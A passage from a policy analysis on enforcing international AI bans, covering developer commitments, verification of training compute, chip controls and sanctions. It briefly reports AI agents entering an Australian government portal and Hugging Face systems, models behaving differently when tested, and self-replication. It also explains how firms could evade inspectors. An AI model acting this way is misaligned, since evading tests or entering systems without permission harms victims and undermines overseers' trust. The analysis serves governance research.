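The developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. That comes close to the Global Call's red line on systems that people cannot switch off, and it covers work inside the laboratory, which the AI Act mostly does not. But the text sets no level of risk at which a company must shut a model down. The developers also agreed to support independent evaluation, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that admits no evaluators today could argue that it need not start. The signatories set no shared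 limits on risk, so each developer can choose its own.

Even the mention of verification differs between versions. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list it among the areas that need urgent results, but the same sentence in the Canadian text omits it. A late edit could explain the omission, and there is no evidence that a company asked for one.

None of these texts can show what the companies would have accepted under pressure. Governments asked them to sign without threatening to legislate if they refused, whereas American CFC producers expected regulation at home.

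### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company that writes its own limit can also remove it. Anthropic wrote in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

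Anthropic's main argument, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that the danger depends on what all frontier developers do, so it could fall behind by slowing down alone. Many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone at the company, says the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if competitors made none like them. That is a fair defence against the charge of deceit, but it also means that strong competition weakened the pledge just when a pause would have mattered most.

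Developers have also dropped or weakened commitments other than the pause. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of the frameworks that developers publish. It counts 86 significant changes to Anthropic's commitments in the move to version 3.0. Of these, 56 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document, 4 strengthened one and 26 added a new one. Across seven developers, about three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments went in the weaker direction, or just under half of all changes if new commitments are included. The exact numbers are uncertain because Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding of the changes and no second person checked it independently, but different Claude models found the same overall direction when they repeated part of the work.

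Anthropic halted some of its work in the summer of 2026, after dropping the pledge. A company may therefore stop without having promised to, but outsiders cannot count on it.

### Advice without a vote

An AI ban could give industry a limited role, modeled on the ozone panel. Engineers from the developers would advise on which tests reveal an ability, how long those tests take, and how a company might cheat. They would serve under their own names alongside academics and government scientists, declare their financial interests and publish their advice. Governments alone would decide what to forbid, what to exempt and when the ban starts. Trial inspections, as in the chemical talks, would let developers show which secrets need protection before the rules are final.

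Developers might lobby their home government to stay out of a treaty whether or not they helped to write it. The history of CFCs suggests that the prospect of regulation at home reduces an industry's opposition more than a role in writing the treaty does.

The most serious objection is that whoever chooses the measurement also decides much of what the ban forbids. Suppose the developers' experts persuaded the inspectorate to cut the earlier self-replication test from 300 runs to 100, perhaps because each run is expensive. A model that self-replicates in one of every hundred attempts would then pass about 37 per cent of the time instead of 5, even though the wording of the ban had not changed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related point that the definitions of key terms in a proposed American framework determine whether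 anyone can enforce it.

Something like this may already be happening in Europe, where private standards bodies are writing the technical standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Corporate Europe Observatory found in 2025 that more than half the members of the main committee worked for companies or consultancies. Some of these members may give excellent advice, but a legislator would need considerable expertise to identify them.

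Governments can limit the problem by writing the acceptable error into the law. If a ban required the test to catch a model that succeeds in one of every hundred attempts 95 per cent of the time, the required number of runs, about 300, would follow from arithmetic, and no adviser could bargain it down. The inspectorate would still have to decide whether the test network resembles the computers a model could reach outside the test and whether the model has the right tools. The developer's engineers will often know more about this than anyone else, and the inspectorate can check their advice only if it has its own experts and similar access to the model.

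## How could a breach be detected?

Even an inspectorate with good engineers needs evidence, and most of the evidence about a frontier model is inside the company that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are true, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts or food. A ban makes judging such claims harder, because a firm that breaks it has a reason to hide the evidence. The earlier model of when a firm obeys depended heavily on p, the chance that the authorities catch and punish a breach. Even if the punishment is severe, p can't be higher than the chance that the authorities notice the breach.

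Most research on detection concerns large training runs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at the American institute RAND, assume that each developer must declare its chips and what it does with them. An inspector then has four things to confirm:

1. The declared work happened as the firm describes it.
2. That work complies with the rule.
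3. The declared data centres did no other large job.
4. There are no large undeclared data centres.

A sensible cheat will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations of the first three kinds but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, the real chance of detection is 20 per cent.

These checks all depend on keeping track of chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, notes that computing power is measurable and that only a few companies have much of it. Other inputs are harder to track because electricity has too many other uses, as Baker and colleagues point out, and data and algorithms take up very little space.

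### What a state can find out alone

Suppose a firm secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training takes about 290 days. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, the cluster draws 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes.

An outside state could start with chip sales. At about $30,000 each, the 10,000 chips in a secret cluster would cost $300 million. Investigators can compare manufacturers' sales and customs records with the data centres they know about, and look for chips that are unaccounted for. This takes no new technology and exposes only commercial secrets, such as who bought what. But Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023, so the cluster would account for only about 0.25% of that year's shipments. A frontier developer also may not need to buy any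 chips, because it can divert ones it already owns.

Satellites can photograph a building, its cooling equipment and its electricity substation, and heat-sensing cameras can show that it runs day and night. Grid records, where a foreign government can get them, show how much power it draws. These methods are mature and reveal little about the firm's technology, but they work best on very large sites. A site with 10,000 chips would draw 14 megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory or a commercial data centre. The firm could also split the chips across ten sites, each drawing only 1.4 megawatts. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assume as a precaution that developers will be able to train across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

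A data centre that trains a forbidden model may look the same from above as one that answers customers' questions, because even a good photograph doesn't show what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues think a state acting alone can learn about a rival's activity in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power, but can't reliably follow the computations inside the rival's data centres.

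Testing products doesn't require permission either. Anyone can buy access to a chatbot or upload a picture to a nudifier site, so testing is the natural way to enforce many use bans. It works less well for capability bans. Baker and colleagues note that testers can't reach systems that a firm keeps for itself, that a dishonest firm may recognise testers' accounts and give them different answers, and that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal how the firm trained it. Models may also behave differently when tested.

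The remaining way to detect a breach is for someone who knows about it to report it. A secret run needs engineers to manage it, and others to buy the chips and maintain the building. If 50 people know about the run and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it while it is under way, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. With only ten people, it falls to 18 per cent. Colleagues influence each other, so the real figures could be far from these, but the number of people involved clearly matters.

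Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but can't say how effective they would be, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. To protect trade secrets, they favour private channels with a narrow scope, through which an employee can report a suspected breach without publishing the firm's code. If an outside firm's home state has not adopted the ban, an employee would be reporting something legal to a foreign government, possibly in breach of her contract. Even American staff who want to report to their own government have limited protection. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that whistleblower protection could win very large majorities in Congress, but it isn't law yet.

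Intelligence agencies can combine all of these sources with intercepted messages and hacked files. They don't need anyone's consent, but other countries will find it hard to check their claims. A government may also keep quiet about a breach if announcing it would reveal how it found out.

### What better methods do to a fixed threshold

The 290 days give investigators time to notice something. But training methods keep improving, and if they improve threefold in a year, the firm can get the same result with a third of the operations. The original 10,000 chips then finish in about 96 days. Alternatively, the firm can take 290 days again with a smaller cluster that is easier to hide. The table assumes that improvement continues at the same rate and the chips stay the same.

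| Years of improvement | Operations needed for the same result | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 290 days | Power for the smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 290 days | 10,000 | 14 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 96 days | 3,300 | 4.7 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 32 days | 1,100 | 1.6 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 11 days | 370 | 0.5 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 4 days | 120 | 0.2 MW |

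Suppose the law forbids any run above 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which the original run exceeds. A year later, a developer can legally train an equally capable model with 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, so even perfect inspectors would find no breach. If the legislature kept lowering the limit to match, by the fourth year its inspectors would be looking for clusters of about 120 chips, which fit in a single room.

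A low limit also gives inspectors less time to catch a breach on a large cluster. The same 10,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in the MIRI draft, in less than three days, so inspectors who came once a month would probably arrive after the model was finished. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips, at least at first.

Chips are also becoming faster and more numerous, which the table leaves out. Baker and colleagues conclude that monitoring computing power cannot permanently stop a particular capability from spreading. They would use verification to track the newest capabilities, so that governments can understand them and prepare defences before those capabilities become cheap. Governments could buy more time by slowing the manufacture of AI chips or restricting the expensive experiments that lead to better algorithms,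 at a high cost. On this view, detection can support a delay of some years, but not a permanent ban on superintelligence.

### If the home state cooperates

A firm's home state can demand records whose contents foreigners would have to guess. It might start with a register of AI chips. Manufacturers would report each chip's serial number and first buyer, and later owners would report every sale, move or disposal. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the register. Baker and colleagues propose tracking such samples from the factory until the chips are destroyed, perhaps with an exemption for owners of only a few.

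The paperwork for a chip register is familiar, but many chips changed hands before any register existed. Scher and colleagues would look for those chips using mandatory reports, intelligence, power data, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. A government must also decide which chips to register. The best gaming processors are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to Harack and colleagues, so the register must either include some consumer hardware or leave a gap.

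A chip can also help to prove where it is. A server in a known place sends it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A smuggler who delays the reply only makes the chip seem further away. The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracts it can send the right answer from a different machine. Hardware makers have had trouble protecting such keys. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification, as Baker and colleagues recount.

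Neither method reveals much about a firm's models. Together, however, they would give inspectors a map of the country's AI data centres, which an enemy could use to choose targets. Baker and colleagues respond that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

During an inspection, officials would count chips, compare serial numbers, and check that seals and cameras were intact. They could also interview staff separately and look for contradictions. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with such visits, usually with an escort from the host country. An inspector in a data centre might still see cooling designs or network layouts that competitors would want, and governments are more nervous if military equipment is nearby. Harack and colleagues advise states to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites now, so that they can admit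 inspectors later.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. A large developer with 100,000 registered chips could use 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, and the register would still be correct. A register is most useful against firms that hide hardware.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that, for about ten years, factories make only chips that can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of the researchers. Under the proposal, inspectors would have less reason to monitor what each new chip was doing, but they would still have to find and watch the millions of older chips.

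### If the firm opens its books

The remaining checks require the firm to let someone examine its computing work, whether voluntarily or because its government makes it do so.

To account for computing power, the firm declares each large job and how many operations it took. Inspectors then estimate how much work the data centre actually did, for instance by attaching power meters to the servers, and compare the totals. Baker and colleagues list several signs of a hidden job: the declared jobs run unusually slowly, the chips draw more power than those jobs should need, or the fine pattern of their power use doesn't match those jobs.

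Measurement error limits this method. If a firm declares 100,000 chips and inspectors can measure their work to within 5 per cent, the firm could take 5,000 chips for a secret run without the discrepancy standing out. At first, those chips would need about 580 days to complete the run of 10²⁶ operations. With threefold improvement each year, they would need 193 days after one year and 64 after two, even if the inspectors' measurements remained just as accurate.

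Power readings can't confirm that a declared job was what the firm said it was. For that, inspectors can re-run samples of it:

1. During training, the firm regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, along with the data and code it used between one copy and the next.
2. It gives the inspectors a cryptographic commitment to each record. This is a short string that reveals nothing about the contents but no longer matches if the firm changes them.
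3. Afterwards, the inspectors choose some intervals at random. They load the copy from the start of each interval and repeat the training on their own trusted chips.
4. They compare the result with the firm's next saved copy, allowing for small differences in rounding.

Checking a single interval might expose a firm that had carelessly invented the entire record. A firm that falsified only one interval in every hundred would be harder to catch. As in the self-replication test, sampling 300 intervals would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. If the training run had 10,000 intervals, checking those 300 would take 3 per cent of the run's computing power, or 300 chips working for 290 days. A government could afford this, but someone would have to build and guard the inspectors' cluster.

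A firm might still construct records that reproduce correctly even though it never did the training they describe. Baker and colleagues say that detecting such forgeries takes further tests, which researchers have not fully developed. The method also exposes the firm's most valuable secrets, since its weights, data and code all have to enter the inspectors' machines. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that both sides guard the cluster. The inspectors would supply and secure the chips, while the firm would monitor every outside connection to ensure that little more than a verdict left the cluster.

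Inspectors could instead tap the cables between servers and record a random sample of the traffic. Training a large model makes thousands of chips exchange data continually, which would look suspicious in a cluster that was supposedly answering customers' questions. But a device on those cables could be used to steal a model or sabotage a data centre. The two sides would have to agree on a simple design, take some of the devices apart to check that nothing had been added, and keep them all off the internet.

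A neater method would be for AI chips to keep their own records. Some already support confidential computing, in which a chip runs only a program that both parties have approved and signs the result, without showing either party the other's data. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has used this kind of technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. The participants in that pilot were willing, and the researchers doubt that present chips are secure enough against a government determined to cheat. Some flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

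Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about devices outside the chip, which they think a focused effort could design, build and install in as little as several months. They want rival states to build a neutral data centre together, where one side brings its encrypted records, the other brings its secret tests, and both receive only the results. They conclude that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious work. The extra time is presumably needed to secure every site and persuade rivals to trust the equipment.

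There is little sign that the five years have started. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues still urge the United States to develop such technology faster so that parties that don't trust each other can reach agreements. A ban that took effect now would depend mainly on informants, spies and ordinary inspections.

### Abilities that need no large training run

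The methods described so far help only if the forbidden ability takes a lot of computing power to create, and many abilities don't. A developer can give an existing model a new skill by training it further on a small set of specialised examples, or use the same technique to remove the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. If the further training takes 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the original run, the 10,000 chips would finish in seven hours. A hundred chips would need 29 days and draw only 140 kilowatts. Baker and colleagues study only jobs that occupy thousands of chips for months, so their study doesn't cover training this small.

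Tools can give a model new abilities without any further training. If a developer connects a model to a web browser, a program that tests computer code and a list of unpatched systems, the model may be able to carry out attacks that it could only describe before. The weights and chips stay the same, and the only addition is ordinary software that an engineer could write in a few days.

Breaches of most of the proposed bans would be hard to detect by monitoring computing power. Nudifier sites can use an image model that someone else has released. A system that manipulates voters might be an ordinary chatbot with access to personal data and a set of instructions. None of the Global Call's ten examples includes an amount of computing power, and most could in principle apply to a modified version of an existing model. Inspectors have to test such systems or find evidence of what people do with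 them.

Rules on AI-enabled weapons are even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues rate them as barely verifiable today and think they would be only somewhat more verifiable after five years of work. Drones move around and carry their own computers, and armies don't want foreign inspectors reading their software.

Some methods remain partly useful even for small changes. A whistleblower can report a week's work as easily as a year's, although fewer people will know about the shorter project. If a model runs only on chips that record everything, inspectors might in theory follow each copy and each use. Baker and colleagues mention this possibility for on-chip records and network taps, the two methods that show the data itself. This tracking would not work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

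### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Someone who works inside a laboratory can see modified models, new tools and internal incidents that do not appear in power data. An embedded evaluator would have a desk and a login much like an employee's, so she could read test results, question engineers and try a model before its release.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit evaluators, and Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Democrat and one Republican in Congress that would embed evaluators in frontier laboratories. Placing them there needs no new hardware, so it could begin sooner than most of the technical methods. But evaluators who learn a laboratory's best ideas might later work for a competitor, so firms will want strict confidentiality terms.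 Those terms could also stop evaluators from telling the public what they find.

An auditor's independence depends on who appoints her. Under the White House accord, each company picks its own auditor, who needs no government licence. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts this as a strength because it avoids the pitfalls of government licensing, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks its public promises. That gives the promises some force under American law. But an auditor who expects to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, and the commission can act only if it learns that a promise was broken. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's arrangement will provide meaningful oversight.

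Miranda Bogen, who studies AI governance at the Center for Democracy & Technology and once worked at Meta, supports outside testing but doubts that testing alone can change how companies behave. According to Broadband Breakfast, a paper she co-wrote in September warns that companies could gain undue influence over their evaluators, and notes that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil liberties. An evaluator checking whether a model could help build a virus may not notice that a customer is using it to read employees' emotions.

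The main difficulty for an outside state is that it may not be told about a breach. An evaluator placed in a laboratory under an American law would have no duty to warn Canada or Kenya unless the law created one. Sixty states with a treaty against self-replicating AI might therefore never learn that a model had copied itself, even if an evaluator saw it happen.

### When outsiders have to wait for the firm

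Two events in 2026 show how much foreign governments rely on what developers and their home state choose to tell them. In one, an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal, and OpenAI was slow to report it. A government whose own system has been entered can investigate better than most, because it has the access logs, but these may show only an account and an internet address. The developer has the instructions it gave the agent and the record of the agent's other actions. Without them, it is hard to tell an agent that escaped from a test from an ordinary intruder.

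In the Hugging Face attack, too, the victim reported the attack first and OpenAI identified its agents afterwards. In both cases the harm took place outside the laboratory, where a victim noticed it. But if a firm merely possesses a banned capability, there may be no victim and no log. A company that reports late may have meant to hide something or may have needed time to work out what happened, and a foreign government usually can't tell which.

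The other event concerned Britain's AI Security Institute, which tries to examine models before their release, while a developer can still fix a problem or cancel the launch. The US government blocked the institute's early access, then lifted the block in October 2026. Even a developer that is willing to cooperate may be unable to if its home state forbids it. Britain is a close American ally with one of the best-known testing bodies, so most other countries would have even less influence over such a decision. They can test a model after its release, as any customer can, but by then people are already using it.

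*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an executive order from June under which developers are to give American officials up to 30 days with a model before its release. The White House intends to keep the framework secret. De Mooy accepts that some of the tests must be classified, but thinks the government could publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as it has long done in export rules for encryption. Other countries would then at least know which abilities the United States considers dangerous, though not whether a particular model has them.

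Mandatory incident reports would reduce the dependence on goodwill. One American bill that De Mooy mentions, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident, but the information could stay in Washington. Australia could instead make its own rule, for example requiring any company that sells AI services there to report within three days if one of its agents enters an Australian government system without permission. Australia would have the same authority over that company as over any other foreign supplier in its market. A company that kept quiet would be breaking Australian law, but Australia could punish it only after learning of the intrusion from someone else.

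## What can outside states do to a firm that ignores a ban?

If Australia learns that a foreign firm has broken its rule, a court can seize what the firm owns in the country. If the firm owns nothing there, it may leave a fine unpaid, as Clearview did in Europe, and the government has to withhold something the firm needs, such as customers, chips, rented computers, money, insurance or staff. Middle powers control part of the supply of each, but the firm's home state can retaliate, and it often has more to retaliate with.

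| Measure | Who controls it | How fast it acts | Does it stop development? | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing markets to the firm | Any state with customers | At once, after a law that may take years | Only if lost sales outweigh the project | The firm geofences; the home state threatens tariffs |
| Barring goods from the firm's country | A coalition of large importers | Years | Only if the home state gives in | Counter-tariffs |
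| Withholding chips or the machines that make them | A few supplier countries | Weeks for chips, years for machines | It slows it | The firm uses its existing chips; the home state builds factories |
| Closing data centres to the firm | The state where they stand | Days | Only the work done there | The firm moves the work home |
| Cutting off finance and insurance | States with large funds, banks or insurers | Months | Rarely, but it raises costs | Other investors; government guarantees |
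| Prosecuting managers | Any state with courts | Years | Only if managers fear arrest | They stay away; the home state refuses extradition |
| Forbidding citizens to assist | The state whose citizens work for the firm | Months | It slows it if key staff leave | The home state offers them citizenship |

### Markets and certificates

LaForge and Orr want middle powers to act together, since a large firm could do without almost any one of their markets. According to PYMNTS, these countries would set joint conditions for market entry, share testing facilities, pool money for safety research and report incidents through a common system. They would also prepare a safety agenda and red lines for a summit in Geneva in June 2027. The shared facilities would help countries that can't afford their own. But a firm that refused the tests would lose only its customers in those countries. In the earlier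 example, the countries would have to make up 45 per cent of the firm's market to stop it from building a new system, and 95 per cent to make it drop an existing one.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose putting pressure on the firm's whole country:

1. An international organisation sets minimum standards for civilian AI and certifies countries whose laws and regulators meet them. It does not certify firms.
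2. Participating states ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries.
3. They may also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.
4. After a transition period, a country may have to adopt these trade rules to keep its own certificate.

Making enforcement a condition of certification would help hold the coalition together. Members of a sanctions regime are usually tempted to let others do the enforcing. Under this proposal, a country that kept trading with an uncertified state would lose its own certificate, so members could avoid enforcing the rules only by organising together.

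The import ban also puts far more money at stake. Suppose the firm's home country exports $400 billion of goods a year to the coalition, and a tenth of them involve AI from that country. Its exporters could lose $40 billion in sales, whereas the firm in the earlier example earned $2 billion a year from the banned capability. Carmakers and machine builders would have a reason to ask their government to accept the standards.

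However, the rule would be hard to apply. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used a chatbot to design a gearbox, so the coalition would have to rely on exporters' declarations. Treating the United States as uncertified would also hurt companies in the coalition, because they use American models themselves and would have to stop putting them into goods they sell to each other. Trager and colleagues were writing about a situation in which states agree on minimum standards, and they expected the leading AI countries to see a benefit in joining. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules had a similar advantage, since the largest CFC producers had already joined the treaty.

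### Withholding chips

Middle powers are strongest in chip manufacturing. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations brief on verification. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, along with the American company Micron, dominate the market for the fast memory these chips need.

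A Dutch embargo would be slow to take effect. ASML's chipmaking machines are already in the factories, so refusing to sell new ones would only limit expansion. *Building the pause button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, states that the machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan. Using the switches would work at once, but it would also stop production of chips for phones and computers that have nothing to do with the ban. An order from Taiwan to stop shipments to one customer would be faster than withholding machines and more precise than switching them off. But Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence.

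ASML's position may also be less secure than campaigners suggest. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* says they slightly overstate the case, because ASML has competitors that could surpass its technology. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. The United States could answer an embargo more directly than China can, because ASML builds the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego. If Washington blocked exports of the light source, ASML could not finish those machines for any customer.

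The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty on training compute, argues that controlling chips lets an agreement work even if some states don't join. A coalition that holds the factories and most of the existing chips can deny them to everyone else. Chips outside the coalition gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members also ban imports of AI services from non-members. If a state still heads towards superintelligence despite sanctions, the coalition may escalate to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or destroying hardware.

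This argument depends on who is in the coalition. Besides the two founders, the United States and China, the MIRI team counts on Taiwan and the Netherlands joining. That coalition would have the leading developers, the chip designers and most of the world's AI chips, while non-members would have little of any of these. The argument is a good answer to the worry that a smaller state might undermine a treaty between the great powers, but it does not show what sixty states could do if the United States stayed out.

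Suppose the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan cut off all new AI chips to an American developer, and a tenth of its stock wears out each year. If training methods improve threefold a year, as in the earlier example, the amount of useful training its chips can do would still grow 2.7-fold a year. Without the embargo, and with a stock that doubled each year, that amount would grow sixfold a year. After three years of the embargo, it would have grown about 20-fold instead of 216-fold. Reaching 216-fold would take about five and a half years, a delay of roughly two and a half years. The delay could be longer, because finding better methods also takes chips, or shorter if the United States expanded its own chip factories. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona.

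The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world has treated states that pursue forbidden weapons, but these examples are not very encouraging either. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, even though it was much poorer and more isolated than the United States. Nobody is likely to try the last steps on the team's ladder against a nuclear-armed superpower.

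Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which states could not import advanced chips unless an international agency had certified how they regulate frontier AI. The plan builds on existing export controls, chiefly American ones. It would work against countries that buy chips from America and its allies, but America would have to help enforce it, so it would do little against an American firm that Washington protects.

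### The hardwired pause

A "hardwired pause", which researchers proposed in October 2026, would have factories make only chips for inference, which means running existing models. These chips would restrict certain operations that training requires. Some versions would go further and build the design and weights of one approved model into the chip. Three of the researchers explain in Mint that such model-specific chips already exist but are a poor investment while new models keep replacing old ones. A pause would make them more attractive.

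Governments would meanwhile register and monitor existing chips and gradually retire them. Scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared research at internationally governed sites. The researchers think the pause could last ten years or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

The researchers' case for enforcement is mostly about scale. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. Anyone who broke a ban to go beyond Astra would have to take over at least that many chips and disguise what they were being used for. Chip purchases also leave records, because a business that buys $10 million of computers wants to deduct them from its taxes. Krueger (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that by their analysis governments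 could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips.

Even a gap this small could eventually matter. If the world has ten million such chips, the missing 0.1 per cent is 10,000 chips. Astra's training used 100,000 chips for five months, so 10,000 chips would need 50 months to train an equal model. If training became three times as efficient each year, they would need less than six months after two years. The cheat would then only have matched a model that was already in use when the pause began, and a ban on research should slow those improvements, but the margin of safety would still shrink every year.

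*Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post introducing a study of enforcement methods, asks whether every policy of this kind eventually breaks down because training runs become too small for governments to catch. The researchers behind the hardwired pause accept that better algorithms would make cheating easier to hide. They also admit that the plan needs a fairly complete chip census and strict factory monitoring, and could make today's developers privileged monopolists.

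A pause in training also leaves today's models running, and some of them can already break into computer systems. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, sets out a similar regime that allows the use of existing models because they are not catastrophically dangerous. If that changed, governments would also have to monitor inference, even on small clusters. Chips that run only approved models would help, but older chips can run any model.

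The main difficulty for an outside state is that the plan assumes the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has paused. Fithian told Nautilus that a superpower determined to keep building could "be slowed down a lot", but that imposing a pause on it would be much harder than agreeing on one. His co-author Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher, suggested that the United States might interest China in a pause by first pausing alone for a while. Neither claims that middle powers could hardwire a pause if both governments opposed it.

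### Cloud services, money and people

A state can order a data centre on its territory to refuse a firm's work, and the order can take effect within days. The order stops only the work done there, so it would hurt a firm that trains abroad to save on electricity but not one that trains at home. The country that supplies the chips can also control the data centre. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. Those five governments can close their data centres to an American firm, but Washington can decide how many chips most other operators there receive.

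Frontier developers need a great deal of outside capital, which gives foreign investors some leverage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion. Suppose funds and banks in the banning states would have provided a fifth of that, or about $8 billion, and the firm has to borrow it elsewhere at an interest rate two percentage points higher. The extra $160 million a year would not be reason enough for a firm earning $2 billion a year from the capability to give it up. A start-up that could not find other funding would be hurt more.

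Insurance can have a wider effect because a few countries' insurers often cover most of an industry. In December 2022 the G7 countries and their partners forbade their insurers to cover ships carrying Russian crude oil sold above $60 a barrel. Those insurers covered most of the world's large tankers, so the rule affected shipping far beyond the countries that made it. Russia responded by assembling a fleet of older ships with other insurance. If foreign insurers refused to cover an AI firm, its home state could provide the cover itself. The United States did something similar for nuclear power in 1957, when Congress capped the operators' liability and promised public money beyond what private insurers would pay.

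Personal liability deters managers who have no reason to fear a fine on the company. The criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria is an attempt to impose it. But countries normally extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both places, so a manager whose home state permits the work is safe as long as she stays there. Some executives might accept never visiting Europe again, but others might not, especially those with family or other businesses there.

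Rules against assistance apply to a state's own citizens, so they need no cooperation from the firm's government. Under the MIRI proposal, members would make it illegal for their people and companies to help banned research anywhere in the world, whether through money, hosting, teaching, equipment or other means. Canada, for example, could forbid its citizens to work on a banned project in California and prosecute them when they came home. The proposal also includes funding for former AI developers to move into safer research, and asylum for whistleblowers, which could help an outside state find breaches it could not otherwise detect.

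These rules could slow a laboratory if many of its best researchers came from countries that had joined the ban. But a government that supports the ban might find it awkward to prosecute someone for a job that is legal and admired where she works, and the United States could offer her citizenship. The rules also share the draft treaty's problem of deciding which research counts.

### How Washington can answer

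The American government rejected centralised international control of AI at the UN in September 2026, and it also opposes a general slowdown. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump dismissed a slowdown that month, arguing that America must stay ahead of China.

The US government has also threatened countries over rules much milder than a ban. In August 2025 Trump said that countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory could face tariffs and restrictions on American chips. Canada had dropped its tax on large technology companies that June, two days after he broke off trade talks over it. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. The threats don't always work. The EU fined X €120 million under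 that act in the same month. But a government risks much less by imposing a fine of that size than by embargoing the chips that American developers need most.

Washington could also withhold the models themselves. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it because of American export controls, and restored it worldwide on 1 July after adding a new safeguard. A government that can take a model away from every country within weeks could do the same to the countries that impose a ban. Those countries would struggle to pay for a replacement. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites projections that training a single frontier model in late 2027 will cost $1 billion to $3 billion, not counting the data centre.

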